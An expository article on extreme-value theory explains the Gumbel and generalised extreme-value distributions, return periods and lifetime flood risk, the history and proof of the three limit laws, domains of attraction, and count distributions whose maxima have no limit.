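# The Gumbel Distribution and Extreme-Value Theory: Estimating Maxima of Repeated Trials

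## What does it mean to estimate a maximum nobody has yet observed?

Extreme-value theory is the branch of probability and statistics that deals with the largest or smallest of many repeated random quantities, such as a river's highest flow in a year or a portfolio's worst daily loss. Engineers, hydrologists and insurers use it mainly to estimate the probabilities of events bigger than any on record, by extrapolating from the record with a small family of curves. The best known is the Gumbel distribution, named after the statistician Emil Julius Gumbel, which describes maxima when the chance of a large value falls off roughly exponentially.

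Suppose a river has been measured for 50 years, and engineers want to build a dam there that can survive a flood expected once in 1,000 years. Very probably nobody has measured such a flood at that spot. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Hazard Analysis* (2019), part of a US dam-safety manual, the record at a site often covers 50 to 100 years, but the risk assessment of a high-hazard dam must consider floods with a yearly probability below 1 in 10,000. Coles's *An Introduction to Statistical Modeling of Extreme Values* (2001) gives a coastal example, a sea wall that must stand for 100 years at a site with ten years of sea-level data.

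In 50 years of data, one year reached the highest flow on record and none exceeded it, so simple counting puts the probability of a higher flow at zero. That estimate is wrong, and these higher flows are the ones the engineers care about. To estimate their probability, the engineers have to assume a shape for the curve above the highest data point, and the main problem is how to choose that shape.

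### The largest of n trials

A *trial* is one draw of the random quantity, here the river's flow on a single day. The *parent distribution* F gives, for every level x, the probability F(x) that a trial comes out at or below x. The *tail* is the upper end of F, where 1 − F(x), the probability of exceeding x, is small. A *quantile* is the level x at which F(x) equals a given probability, so a trial stays at or below the 0.99 quantile with probability 0.99. Trials are *independent* if the outcome of one doesn't change the probabilities for the others. Daily river flows are not independent, since a flood lasts for days, but the independent case has the simplest algebra and the theory starts from it.

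Take n independent trials from the same parent distribution and call the largest M. For M to be at or below x, every single trial must be at or below x. Independence allows us to multiply the probabilities:

P(M ≤ x) = F(x) × F(x) × … × F(x) = F(x)^n

This is exact for every n, so nothing has to be estimated when F is fully known. *Extreme Value Distributions* (Kotz and Nadarajah, 2000) traces work on extremes back to 1709, when Nicolas Bernoulli considered n points lying at random on a line of length t and asked for the average distance from the origin to the farthest one. Here F(x) = x/t, so the farthest point lies within x with probability (x/t)^n, and its average distance is nt/(n + 1). With nine points on a one-metre line, the farthest is on average 90 centimetres from the origin.

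A hydrologist is in a worse position because she doesn't know F. She could estimate it by fitting a curve to all 18,250 daily flows in the 50-year record, then raise the estimate to the power 365 to get the distribution of the yearly maximum. Coles warns against this because very small discrepancies in the estimate of F can become substantial ones in F^n.

The 1,000-year flood she wants to estimate has a probability of 0.001 in any one year, so she needs the level x at which F(x)^365 = 0.999. F(x) must then be about 0.9999973, which means the river exceeds that level on roughly one day in 365,000. Her record covers a twentieth of that many days. Now suppose her fitted curve overstates F(x) by 0.00001 at that level, an error that no plot of the daily data would reveal. The true yearly chance of exceeding the level is then about 0.0046, so her 1,000-year flood comes about once in 215 years.

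Thousands of daily flow values don't help much, because nearly all of them are ordinary flows from the middle of the distribution. These dominate the fit, and curves that agree closely in the middle can differ greatly in the tail.

Extreme-value theory avoids the problem by describing the shape of F^n for large n, whatever the parent distribution F may be. At any fixed x where F(x) is below 1, F(x)^n shrinks to zero as n grows (0.99^365 is about 0.026), so this limit is not useful. But if one shifts and rescales the maximum as n grows, its distribution can approach a stable form, and only three types of limit law are possible, including the Gumbel law. Similarly, the central limit theorem lets statisticians use the normal distribution for averages without knowing the distribution of the individual values. The hydrologist then treats the limit law as an approximation for her own finite n and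 estimates its few constants from the observed maxima alone.

Coles concedes that extrapolating to unseen levels takes a "leap of faith", even with mathematics behind it. He defends it on the grounds that applications demand extrapolation anyway, and that a method with some rationale is better than one with none. That seems right, but the justification has limits. The mathematics narrows the choice of curves, which is very useful, but it adds no data and offers no guarantee for a river whose largest floods come from a process that the record has never captured.

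### Return levels, return periods and lifetime risk

In practice the analyst divides the trials into equal groups, or blocks, and keeps the largest value from each. That value is the *block maximum*. The usual block is a year, so 50 years of daily flows become 50 annual maxima. Write G(x) for the probability that the maximum of a year is at or below x. The *T-year return level* is the level that the annual maximum exceeds with probability 1/T, which makes it a quantile of G:

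G(x_T) = 1 − 1/T

T is the *return period*. The 1,000-year flood is the 0.999 quantile of the annual maximum, and the 100-year flood is the 0.99 quantile.

A flood with a return period of T years has a probability of 1/T in every year, so a "100-year flood" has a 1 percent chance each year. The phrase has long misled people into expecting one such flood per century, with a long safe interval after each. In *Hundred years of return period*, Volpi, Fiori and colleagues (2015), who credit the concept to the American engineer Fuller in 1914, point out that the definition does not imply this. If years are independent, a 100-year flood this spring leaves next year's chance at 1 percent.

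The "return" in the name refers to an average wait. Let p = 1/T be the yearly chance of exceeding the level. The probability that the first exceedance comes in year t, after t − 1 years without one, is (1 − p)^(t−1) × p. The mean of this distribution is 1/p, or T years, but individual waits vary widely. For a 100-year event, the standard deviation of the wait is 99.5 years, almost as long as the mean, and half of all waits end within 69 years.

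For somebody who owns a dam or a house on a flood plain, the useful quantity is the chance of at least one exceedance while the structure stands. Over a lifetime of L years, the chance of escaping every year is (1 − 1/T)^L. The *lifetime risk* is the remainder:

R = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^L

With T = 100 and L = 50 this gives 1 − 0.99^50 = 0.395. A building designed to withstand just the 100-year flood therefore has a 39.5 percent chance of meeting a worse one within 50 years. The formula gives the following risks for other combinations:

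| Return period | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 years | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 years | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

When the lifetime equals the return period, the risk is about 63 percent for any large T. A century therefore has a 37 percent chance of no 100-year flood, and it has a 26 percent chance of two or more. A second "100-year flood" within a few decades is weak evidence that anyone miscalculated. The table also shows why dam engineers use return periods that seem extremely long. Limiting the risk over a century to 1 percent requires a return period of about 9,950 years.

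The same formula applies to past records as well as future floods. A 50-year record has only a 4.9 percent chance of containing a flood above the 1,000-year level, so engineers usually have to estimate that level without having observed a flood that high. The highest flood in the record is also a poor guide to its own rarity, because the largest flood in 50 years has a 39.5 percent chance of exceeding the 100-year level. Among 1,000 rivers far enough apart to flood independently, a 1,000-year flood happens somewhere about once a year.

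All of this assumes *stationarity*, meaning that the distribution of the trials stays the same over time. Coles illustrates the point with the annual maximum sea levels at Port Pirie in South Australia, measured from 1923 to 1987. The data show no strong sign of change, but that doesn't guarantee that the next 1,000 years will be like those 65. He prefers to speak of a level that, under current conditions, has a low probability of occurring in a given year. On that reading, the 1,000-year flood is one that has a 0.001 probability of occurring this year.

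A single gauge may not support even that modest claim. The Bureau of Reclamation manual lists the rarest floods that different kinds of data can credibly be used to estimate. Flow records from the site alone typically support estimates down to a yearly probability of 1 in 100, or 1 in 200 in the best case. Adding paleoflood data, the traces that ancient floods left in sediments and landforms, extends the typical range to 1 in 4,000. These limits are working judgements, and other engineers might set them differently, but hydrologists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) also find large uncertainties when they extend a site's flow record below a probability of 1 in 1,000. By the manual's standard, the 50-year record in our example isn't enough by itself for a credible estimate of the 1,000-year flood. The analyst can still compute one from the formula, and it will look just as precise as the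 estimate for the 20-year flood.

### How the theory came about

Kotz and Nadarajah trace the main early demand for the theory to astronomy. An astronomer with one outlying measurement had to decide whether it was a mistake to discard or an extreme that a long series of sound measurements would eventually produce. Gumbel, however, wrote in 1958, "The oldest problems connected with extreme values arise from floods" (quoted in Katz, Parlange and Naveau, 2002, *Statistics of extremes in hydrology*).

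The systematic work began in 1922, when Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz, a Russian-born statistician in Berlin, studied the range (the gap between the largest and smallest values) in samples from a normal distribution. In that work, he was the first to state clearly that the largest value has a distribution of its own. Within a year, Richard von Mises had calculated the mean of that distribution and Dodd its median. Most of this early work assumed that the samples came from a normal distribution.

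In 1927, the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet asked the more general question of which distributions the maximum can approach as the sample grows, and found one of them. A year later, the British statisticians Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett independently identified three possible types. In 1936, von Mises gave simple sufficient conditions for telling which type a given parent distribution leads to. Boris Gnedenko gave necessary and sufficient conditions in 1943, along with what Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, describe as the first rigorous proof that no fourth type exists.

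Emil Julius Gumbel (1891–1966) was a Munich-born statistician and pacifist. MacTutor's *Emil Julius Gumbel's publications* recounts that he documented more than 300 political murders by the German right after the First World War and the courts' failure to punish them. He lost his licence to teach at Heidelberg in 1932 and worked on extreme values in exile in France. In 1940 he fled again, to the United States, where he held a chair at Columbia University from 1953.

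Engineers had been fitting curves to annual floods by eye and habit. Kotz and Nadarajah credit Gumbel with being the first to alert them to the formal mathematical theory, and many hydrologists went on to adopt the law that now has his name. In *The Return Period of Flood Flows*, Gumbel (1941) required from the start that climate and river basin not change in any important way, either during the years of observation or during the years being forecast. He wrote, "It is only under these obvious conditions that forecasts can be made."

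Gumbel also had to answer critics who found the method physically absurd. The Gumbel law has no upper limit, so it gives some probability, however tiny, to a flood of any size, but no river basin can deliver unlimited water. Gumbel replied in the 1941 paper that it was doubtful whether limits to a river's discharge existed. He was still defending unbounded distributions in *Statistics of Extremes* (1958), the first book devoted to the subject, where he compared them to the use of infinity in calculus. The comparison is fair for the mathematics, but an engineer can't use it to determine whether a particular river's 1,000-year flood is far below the physical limit or close to it, and 50 annual maxima will seldom show that either.

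## Why can maxima follow only three limit laws?

As n grows, the distribution F(x)^n of the maximum M_n tends to 0 or 1 at each x, a limit that de Haan (2012), in *Introduction to Extreme Value Theory*, calls degenerate. To obtain a nondegenerate limit, one subtracts from M_n a number b_n that tracks its typical location, then divides by a positive number a_n that tracks its spread.

The *extremal types theorem*, or Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, concerns what can appear after this rescaling. Suppose that for some constants a_n > 0 and b_n,

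P((M_n − b_n)/a_n ≤ x) = F(a_n x + b_n)^n → G(x) as n → ∞

and that G is not degenerate. Then, apart from a change of location and scale, G is one of three laws:

- Gumbel (type I): G(x) = exp(−e^(−x)) for every x
- Fréchet (type II): G(x) = exp(−x^(−α)) for x > 0, and 0 below
- reversed Weibull (type III): G(x) = exp(−(−x)^α) for x < 0, and 1 above

The exponent α can be any positive number. All three laws occur as limits, as Weisstein notes in *Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko Theorem*. Many authors call type III just "Weibull", but the Weibull law that engineers use for lifetimes is its mirror image.

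The constants a_n and b_n are not unique, but Smith and Weissman prove a lemma of Khinchine's showing that a different choice can only shift or stretch the limit, not change its type. The same parent distribution therefore can't lead to the Gumbel law under one rescaling and the Fréchet law under another.

### How far the central limit theorem is a guide

The central limit theorem shifts and rescales sums in the same way. If we subtract n times the mean from the sum of n independent trials with finite variance, then divide by √n times their standard deviation, the result approaches the normal distribution. Imperial College London's *Extreme-Value Theory* (2013) notes that both problems involve an nth power, of the distribution function for maxima and of its Fourier transform for sums. Amir's *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem* (2019) derives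 the limits for sums and for maxima by almost the same steps.

Centered sums approach the normal law whenever the parent distribution has finite variance, and the scaling factor is always √n. Maxima have three possible limits, and their normalizing constants depend on the parent's tail. For example, a parent whose tail falls like x^(−3) has finite variance, so its sums approach the normal law, but its maxima approach the Fréchet law. Sabhapandit (2019) explains in *Extremes and Records* that typical values dominate the sum when the variance is finite, while the maximum comes from the tail.

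The theorem also assumes that a limit exists, and for some ordinary parent distributions none does. De Haan lists the geometric and Poisson distributions, both of which produce whole numbers. For example, the number of heads before the first tail when tossing a fair coin follows a geometric distribution. In 1,024 attempts, the chance that the largest count is 9 or less is 0.368. In 2,048 attempts, the chance that it is 10 or less is again 0.368, so the distribution has moved up by one. Between those sample sizes it has a different shape, and the cycle repeats with every doubling of the number of attempts, n. The maximum varies by only a few units however large n is, so the steps between whole numbers never become negligible, and no rescaling removes them.

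Continuous parents without a limit are "hard to construct but they do exist", in Smith and Weissman's words. One of their examples is F(x) = 1 − 1/log x for x > e (log here always means the natural logarithm). Its tail falls so slowly that a single trial has a 7 percent chance of exceeding a million. Another has the tail (1 + δ sin(log x))/x for a small δ, which keeps oscillating around 1/x. They mention a result of Resnick's about this second parent. Suppose each pair consists of one trial from it and one from the same parent with −δ in place of δ, and we keep the larger. Maxima of such pairs do have a limit, because the two tails nearly add and the oscillations cancel.

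This should not worry hydrologists much. Smith and Weissman say that in practice nearly all continuous distributions have a limit. People who work with small counts have more reason to worry.

### Three parents, three limits

All three derivations depend on the expected number of trials that exceed a level. Call this number τ. Each of n trials exceeds x with probability 1 − F(x), so τ = n(1 − F(x)), and the chance that none of them does is

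F(x)^n = (1 − τ/n)^n

For a fixed τ, this probability approaches e^(−τ) as n grows. With τ = 1, it is 0.349 for ten trials and 0.3677 for 1,000, close to the limit of 0.3679. We therefore need levels that rise with n in such a way that the expected number of exceedances converges.

**Exponential parent.** Here 1 − F(x) = e^(−x) for x ≥ 0. At the level x + log n, the expected number of exceedances is n × e^(−x − log n) = e^(−x), whatever n is. Therefore

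P(M_n − log n ≤ x) = (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n → exp(−e^(−x))

This is the Gumbel law, with b_n = log n and a_n = 1. The maximum increases slowly as n grows, and its spread approaches a constant.

The exact mean of this maximum is easy to find, which allows a check. *Probable Approximate Coordination* (2023) gives an argument that one can picture with light bulbs. Switch on 1,000 bulbs whose lifetimes are independent and exponential with a mean of one year. The first failure comes after 1/1,000 of a year on average. Exponential lifetimes have no memory, meaning that a bulb still burning has the same prospects as a new one, so the next wait averages 1/999 of a year, then 1/998, and so on until the last bulb, which burns alone for one more year on average. The longest lifetime of the 1,000 therefore has the mean

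1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 = 7.485

*Online Pen Testing* (2022) proves the same formula by direct integration. The limit law predicts log 1,000 plus the mean of the standard Gumbel law, which is Euler's constant, 0.577, for a total of 6.908 + 0.577 = 7.485. According to the expansion in USC's *About Harmonic Numbers* (2023), the error is about 1/(2n), or 0.0005 here. Even with ten bulbs, the prediction of 2.880 is close to the exact value of 2.929. However, maxima approach the Gumbel law unusually quickly when the parent distribution is exponential, and far more slowly for others.

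**Pareto parent.** Now let 1 − F(x) = x^(−α) for x ≥ 1. Adding a constant to the level no longer keeps the expected number of exceedances fixed, but multiplying does. At the level n^(1/α) x it is n × (n^(1/α) x)^(−α) = x^(−α), so

P(M_n/n^(1/α) ≤ x) = (1 − x^(−α)/n)^n → exp(−x^(−α)) for x > 0

This is the Fréchet law, with b_n = 0 and a_n = n^(1/α). For α = 3, the median of the largest of 1,000 trials is 11.3, and for a million it is 113. For the exponential parent, the same thousandfold increase adds 6.9 to the maximum. The spread of the Pareto maximum also grows tenfold, so more trials make the largest value less predictable in absolute terms.

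**Uniform parent.** Let F(x) = x between 0 and 1. The maximum presses against its ceiling of 1, and what needs magnifying is the gap. At the level 1 + x/n, with x negative, the expected number of exceedances is −x, and

P(n(M_n − 1) ≤ x) = (1 + x/n)^n → e^x for x ≤ 0

This is the reversed Weibull law with α = 1, b_n = 1 and a_n = 1/n. The limit law gives an average gap of 1/n, while the exact average is 1/(n + 1). For Bernoulli's nine points on a one-metre line, the limit law puts the farthest at about 89 centimetres on average, instead of 90. Sabhapandit treats other parent distributions with a ceiling similarly. If the density near the ceiling behaves like the distance to it raised to the power β − 1, the limit has α = β, and the gap shrinks like n^(−1/β).

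### Why there is no fourth law

Three worked examples don't rule out a fourth limit. The proof that none exists starts from a consistency requirement. Split mn trials into m blocks of n trials each. The largest trial overall is also the largest of the m block maxima. Now let n grow while m stays fixed. Each rescaled block maximum approaches G, so the largest of the m approaches G(x)^m. But it is also the maximum of mn trials, which approaches G itself under its own rescaling. By Khinchine's lemma, the two limits can differ only in location and scale, so for every m there must be constants A_m > 0 and B_m with

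G(x)^m = G(A_m x + B_m)

A law G is *max-stable* if, for every m, the largest of m independent draws from G has the same law as a single draw, after shifting and rescaling. The possible limit laws for maxima are exactly the max-stable laws. Any max-stable law is a limit because the maxima of its own draws, shifted and rescaled, follow that same law for every m.

Sabhapandit solves the equation by elementary means. Suppose first that A_m = 1 for every m, so that taking the maximum only shifts the law. Define h(x) = −log(−log G(x)), which never falls as x rises. Raising G to the power m multiplies −log G by m, and so lowers h by log m. The equation becomes

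h(x + B_m) = h(x) − log m

Moving a certain fixed distance along the axis thus always changes h by log 2, and moving another fixed distance always changes it by log 3. Combinations of these two steps can come arbitrarily close to any point, so a function that never falls and obeys both rules must be a straight line. Choosing the origin and unit of x so that h(x) = x and undoing the two logarithms gives G(x) = exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel law.

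Otherwise A_m differs from 1 for every m above 1. The rescaling then leaves exactly one point unchanged, x* = B_m/(1 − A_m). At this point G(x*)^m = G(x*), which holds only if G(x*) is 0 or 1. So x* is an end of the law's range, the lower end if G(x*) = 0 and the upper end if G(x*) = 1. If we measure x from x*, the equation simplifies to G(x)^m = G(A_m x).

Multiplying x by a constant shifts its logarithm, so the straight-line argument works again with log x on the axis, or −log(−x) if x* is the upper end. A line of slope α gives −log G = x^(−α) on the first axis, which is the Fréchet law, and −log G = (−x)^α on the second, which is the reversed Weibull law. These two laws have an extra parameter α because a change of units only shifts a line on a logarithmic axis, leaving its slope unchanged. The Gumbel law doesn't need this parameter, since a change of units can set the slope of its line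 to 1.

### One formula for all three

De Haan's proof solves for the quantiles of G instead and reaches all three laws at once. The result is the *generalised extreme-value (GEV) distribution*:

G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The formula holds wherever the square bracket is positive. The location μ and the scale σ > 0 fix position and spread, though they are not the mean and the standard deviation. The *shape parameter* ξ determines the type:

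- ξ > 0 gives the Fréchet law with α = 1/ξ. Its tail falls like a power of x, and it has a lower limit at μ − σ/ξ.
- ξ = 0 gives the Gumbel law, because [1 + ξz]^(−1/ξ) approaches e^(−z) as ξ shrinks to zero.
- ξ < 0 gives the reversed Weibull law with α = −1/ξ. The point μ − σ/ξ, which now lies above μ, is an upper limit.

Some hydrology texts reverse the sign of ξ, so a published value of 0.1 can mean either a heavy tail or a finite maximum, depending on the convention.

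Smith and Weissman credit von Mises with recasting the three types in this form, although the usual citation, as in *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima* (2025), is to Jenkinson's work of 1955. The 2025 paper also describes how to use the theorem without knowing a_n and b_n, which depend on the unknown parent distribution. A hydrologist works with one fixed n, 365 days, so she can "undo" the rescaling. If (M_n − b_n)/a_n approximately follows a GEV distribution, then so does M_n, with the same ξ and with a_n and b_n absorbed into the scale and location. She can therefore estimate the three GEV parameters directly from the annual maxima.

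The fitted law is still an approximation at n = 365, and nothing in the theorem bounds its error.

### Properties of the Gumbel law

Write z = (x − μ)/σ. The Gumbel distribution function is exp(−e^(−z)), and its density is

g(x) = (1/σ) exp(−z − e^(−z))

The density peaks at μ, where the distribution function equals 1/e, or 0.368. The median is μ − σ log(log 2), or about μ + 0.367σ. The mean is higher still, at μ + 0.577σ, because the distribution is skewed to the right. A Gumbel variable exceeds μ + 3σ with probability 4.9 percent, but it falls below μ − 3σ only about twice in a billion draws.

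MathWorld's *Extreme Value Distribution* computes the moments using a substitution equivalent to the fact that μ − σ log E follows the Gumbel law if E is an exponential variable with mean 1. The average of −log E is Euler's constant, hence the 0.577. The variance is π²σ²/6, so the standard deviation is 1.28σ. The π² can also be derived from the light bulbs. The waits between failures are independent, and their variances, counting back from the last bulb, are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a series that sums to π²/6.

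Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and is zero for the normal distribution. It is 1.14 for every Gumbel distribution, because the only parameters, μ and σ, shift and stretch the distribution, which doesn't change its skewness. If a very long record of annual maxima has a clearly different skewness, no choice of μ and σ will make the Gumbel distribution fit it. With 50 maxima the comparison is weaker evidence, because chance alone can greatly change the skewness of so small a sample.

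### What happens with m times as many trials

Max-stability has a practical use here, since the largest flood in 50 years is the maximum of 50 annual maxima. If these are independent and follow the Gumbel law, then the largest of m of them has the distribution

exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/σ))^m = exp(−m e^(−(x − μ)/σ)) = exp(−e^(−(x − μ − σ log m)/σ))

This is again a Gumbel law, with the same scale σ and a location higher by σ log m. Doubling the number of years adds 0.69σ to the location, and multiplying it by ten adds 2.30σ, regardless of the initial number of years.

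For other shapes, Belzile and Davison (2026), in *How Long Should a Block Be?*, give the corresponding rule. The shape ξ stays the same, the scale becomes σm^ξ, and the location becomes μ + σ(m^ξ − 1)/ξ. Suppose a river's annual peak flow has μ = 500 and σ = 100 cubic metres per second. The location and scale of the largest peak in a longer period then depend strongly on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Location, 50 years | Scale, 50 years | Location, 500 years | Scale, 500 years |
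|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 771 | 46 | 856 | 29 |
| 0 (Gumbel) | 891 | 100 | 1,121 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1,093 | 219 | 1,733 | 347 |

With ξ = −0.2, no flood can exceed 1,000 cubic metres per second, and the maxima cluster near that limit. With ξ = 0.2, the typical 500-year maximum is about twice that limit and much harder to predict. The three rivers have the same μ and σ for a single year, so their annual peaks would look much alike in a short record. An engineer who sets ξ to zero to simplify the formula is therefore making a strong assumption about the 500-year flood, and she needs more than a good fit to ordinary years to justify it.

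### Minima

Sometimes the smallest value is the one that matters. Imperial College London gives the examples of a convoy, which moves at the speed of its slowest ship, and a chain, which is as strong as its weakest link. Amir writes that Fisher and Tippett came to the subject through the strength of cotton fibres.

Minima need no new theory, because the smallest of a set of numbers is minus the largest of their negatives:

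min(X_1, …, X_n) = −max(−X_1, …, −X_n)

The analyst changes the sign of the data, treats them as maxima, and changes the sign back. The Gumbel law for minima is therefore the mirror image of the one for maxima:

P(min ≤ x) = 1 − exp(−e^((x − μ)/σ))

The Gumbel law for minima, the mirror image of the one for maxima, has mean μ − 0.577σ and skewness −1.14. Multiplying the number of trials by m lowers its location by σ log m. The mirror image of type III is the ordinary Weibull law, which has a lower limit instead of an upper one.

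The limit law for a minimum depends on the lower end of the parent distribution, so the same parent can lead to different types for its maxima and minima. If many light bulbs have exponential lifetimes, the longest lifetime approximately follows the Gumbel law. The first failure among n bulbs comes after time x with probability e^(−nx), so the time of that failure follows a Weibull law exactly. But a lower bound of zero doesn't guarantee the Weibull law. Smith and Weissman's counterexample is the lognormal distribution (the law of a variable whose logarithm is normal). Its values are always positive, but they become rare so quickly near zero that its minima follow the Gumbel law.

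According to MathWorld, the Wolfram Language function for Gumbel maxima is called ExtremeValueDistribution, while GumbelDistribution is the version for minima. A hydrologist who chose GumbelDistribution because of its name would fit her flood peaks with a distribution skewed in the wrong direction and badly underestimate the rare floods.

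## When does the Gumbel law apply, and how large must the sample be?

An engineer who fits the Gumbel law to annual floods assumes that the parent distribution lies in the law's *domain of attraction*, the set of distributions whose rescaled maxima converge to it. She also assumes that 365 trials are enough for the limit to be a good approximation. The second assumption can fail badly even when the first holds. For example, the normal distribution is in the Gumbel domain, but its maxima converge so slowly that even a million trials leave a noticeable error.

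### Von Mises's condition

The exponential distribution leads to the Gumbel law because its tail shrinks by the same factor over every unit of distance. Other parents have the same limit if their tails come close to doing this over short stretches. To make this precise, take a parent with density f and define

h(x) = (1 − F(x))/f(x)

The function h is the reciprocal of f/(1 − F), which reliability engineers call the hazard rate. It has the same unit as x. The tail probability 1 − F shrinks by a factor of roughly e, or 2.718, between x and x + h(x). For the exponential distribution with mean 1, h equals 1 everywhere. For the standard normal distribution, h is 0.30 at x = 3 and 0.24 at x = 4, because the normal tail shrinks proportionally faster as x grows.

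Von Mises's condition for the Gumbel law is that the slope of h vanishes far out in the tail:

h'(x) → 0 as x approaches the upper end of the parent's range

The function h may grow without limit or shrink to zero, as long as it changes by a negligible proportion over a distance of h(x).

Smith and Weissman give a short proof. The logarithm of the tail has slope −1/h(x). If h were constant above some level u, the probability of exceeding u + x h(u) would be exactly e^(−x) times the probability of exceeding u. When h' is close to zero, h is nearly constant over that distance, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to e^(−x). Let b_n be the level that a single trial exceeds with probability 1/n, and let a_n = h(b_n). Among n trials, the expected number above b_n is 1, so the expected number above b_n + a_n x approaches e^(−x). The probability that no trial exceeds b_n + a_n x therefore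 approaches exp(−e^(−x)), which is the Gumbel law.

The argument also works for the other two limit laws. If h'(x) approaches some number ξ, the maxima approach the GEV distribution with shape ξ. The Pareto distribution has h(x) = x/α, with slope 1/α, and the uniform distribution has h(x) = 1 − x, with slope −1. Both slopes match the shapes calculated directly in the previous section.

For the normal distribution, h(x) is close to 1/x when x is large. Its slope is close to −1/x², which tends to zero, so normal maxima follow the Gumbel law in the limit. Bovier, in *Extreme values of random processes*, works out the constants. He starts from the approximation e^(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)) for the normal tail and sets it equal to 1/n. The first guess for the solution is √(2 log n), and one round of correction gives

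b_n ≈ √(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n)), with a_n ≈ 1/√(2 log n)

When the number of trials increases from 1,000 to a million, b_n rises from 3.12 to 4.77 and a_n falls from 0.27 to 0.19. The typical maximum therefore rises by only 1.65 standard deviations, and the maximum becomes less variable.

A more flexible example is the Weibull-type tail 1 − F(x) = exp(−x^k) for x ≥ 0, where k can be any positive number. Here

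h(x) = x^(1−k)/k and h'(x) = ((1 − k)/k) x^(−k)

The slope of h(x) tends to zero as x grows for every k, so all these parent distributions are in the Gumbel domain. With k = 2, the tail falls about as quickly as the normal tail. With k = 0.5, the tail falls much more slowly than the exponential tail, and h(x) = 2√x grows without limit, but its slope of 1/√x still tends to zero.

The Gumbel domain therefore contains some tails that are heavier than exponential, the best known being the lognormal. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, h(x) is close to σ²x/log x for large x. This is almost proportional to x, as h(x) would be for a power law, but the division by log x makes the slope of h tend to zero. Many authors call the lognormal heavy-tailed because its tail is heavier than exponential, but it is not heavy-tailed in the sense used here because its ξ is zero.

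Parent distributions with an upper bound can also be in the Gumbel domain. Suppose 1 − F(x) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − x)) for x between 0 and 1. Then h(x) = (1 − x)², and its slope, −2(1 − x), goes to zero at the upper bound. So even if Gumbel's critics were right that a river's flow is bounded, that alone wouldn't rule out his law for the maxima. The limiting law depends on how 1 − F(x) falls to zero near the bound. If it falls like a power of the remaining distance, as it does for the uniform distribution, the limiting law is the reversed Weibull.

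### Conditions that are also necessary

Von Mises's condition is sufficient but not necessary. It requires a smooth density, and a small ripple in the density can keep h' from approaching a limit even when the maxima converge. De Haan completed Gnedenko's necessary and sufficient conditions in his 1970 thesis.

De Haan's version uses the level U(y) that a trial exceeds with probability 1/y, so that U(1,000) is the level exceeded once in 1,000 trials on average. A parent is in the Gumbel domain if and only if, for every t > 0,

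(U(ty) − U(y))/(U(ey) − U(y)) → log t as y → ∞

For a GEV distribution with shape ξ ≠ 0, the limit on the right is (t^ξ − 1)/(e^ξ − 1). For a parent in the Gumbel domain, the condition implies that if we repeatedly increase the number of trials tenfold, the ratio of each rise in the level to the previous rise approaches 1. For other shapes, the ratio approaches 10^ξ, which is above 1 for a power law and below 1 for a reversed Weibull limit.

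The lognormal distribution with σ = 1 shows how long this can take. Going from 1,000 trials to 10,000 raises U by 19.2, and the next two tenfold increases raise it by 29.9 and 44.8. The ratios between successive rises are 1.56 and 1.50, which is what a power law with ξ of about 0.18 would produce. The ratios eventually fall to 1, but someone with only these numbers would have no reason to suspect it.

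Piterbarg and Scherbakova (2020), in *On accompanying measures and asymptotic expansions in limit theorems*, use another equivalent condition for parents without an upper limit, which Balkema and de Haan proved in 1972. Such a parent is in the Gumbel domain exactly when its tail equals a tail that satisfies von Mises's condition, multiplied by a factor that converges to a positive constant. A parent in the Gumbel domain therefore stays there if its tail gains a ripple that shrinks to zero relative to the tail.

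Piterbarg and Scherbakova call the Gumbel domain "extremely wide" compared with the other two. The Fréchet domain contains only parents whose tails behave like a power of x, apart from a slowly changing factor. The Gumbel domain includes tails from exp(−x^k) with a large k to exp(−(log x)^p) with p only slightly above 1, where p = 1 would be a power law. They point out that knowing a parent belongs to this domain far from fully describes its tail. An insurer who knows that losses are in the Gumbel domain still doesn't know whether the tail is closer to a normal one or to a power law, and the premium depends heavily on which it is.

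### Parents with no limit

Some common parent distributions belong to no domain of attraction, and most of these produce whole numbers. Because counts rise in steps of one, the analyst can't choose a level between two whole numbers to get the expected number of exceedances she wants. How much this matters depends on the fraction of the tail that remains after one more step, (1 − F(m + 1))/(1 − F(m)), for large m.

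For the coin-tossing counts in the previous section, the ratio is always one half, so their maximum repeats its cycle each time n doubles.

For the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, the ratio tends to zero. Sethuraman (2003), in *A clustering law for some discrete order statistics*, states Anderson's 1970 result that this happens if and only if the maximum falls, with a probability approaching 1, on one of two neighbouring whole numbers that depend on n. Suppose accidents at each of 1,000 road junctions follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of one a year. The highest count in a year is then 5 with probability 0.53 and 6 with probability 0.37. With 10,000 junctions, it is 6 with probability 0.43 and 7 with probability 0.47.

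The probabilities of the two values do not converge as n grows. *Oscillations for order statistics of some discrete processes* (Ottolini, 2020) describes a histogram of many such maxima as two adjacent columns whose heights keep oscillating between 0 and 1. For any height in that range, the left column approaches it along a suitable sequence of n. The maxima therefore have no limiting distribution.

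Briggs, Song and Prellberg followed these swings numerically for n up to 10^40 in *A note on the distribution of the maximum of a set* (2009). They needed the maximum for a problem about random networks, where it is the number of links at the best-connected node. They also found that an older formula for the location of the maximum, log n/log log n, is very inaccurate. For the 1,000 junctions, the older formula gives 3.6 and their refined formula gives 4.7, while the most probable maximum is 5.

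*On the maximum of periodic integer valued sequences* lists the binomial and negative binomial as further parent distributions whose maxima have no extreme-value limit. A binomial count has a largest possible value, which it takes with positive probability, so the maximum of enough trials equals that value. The negative binomial has a geometric tail, and the distribution of its maximum oscillates as it does for the coin tosses.

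Maxima of whole-number data can still converge if the ratio tends to 1, because each step then removes a negligible part of the tail. For instance, the maxima of whole-number versions of the Pareto distribution approach the Fréchet law. Rounding is also harmless in practice when h(b_n) is many times the unit of measurement, as when river flows are recorded to the nearest cubic metre per second and h is 100 cubic metres per second at the level of a typical annual flood. It is a concern for yearly counts of fatal accidents, where h is not many times the unit of one accident.

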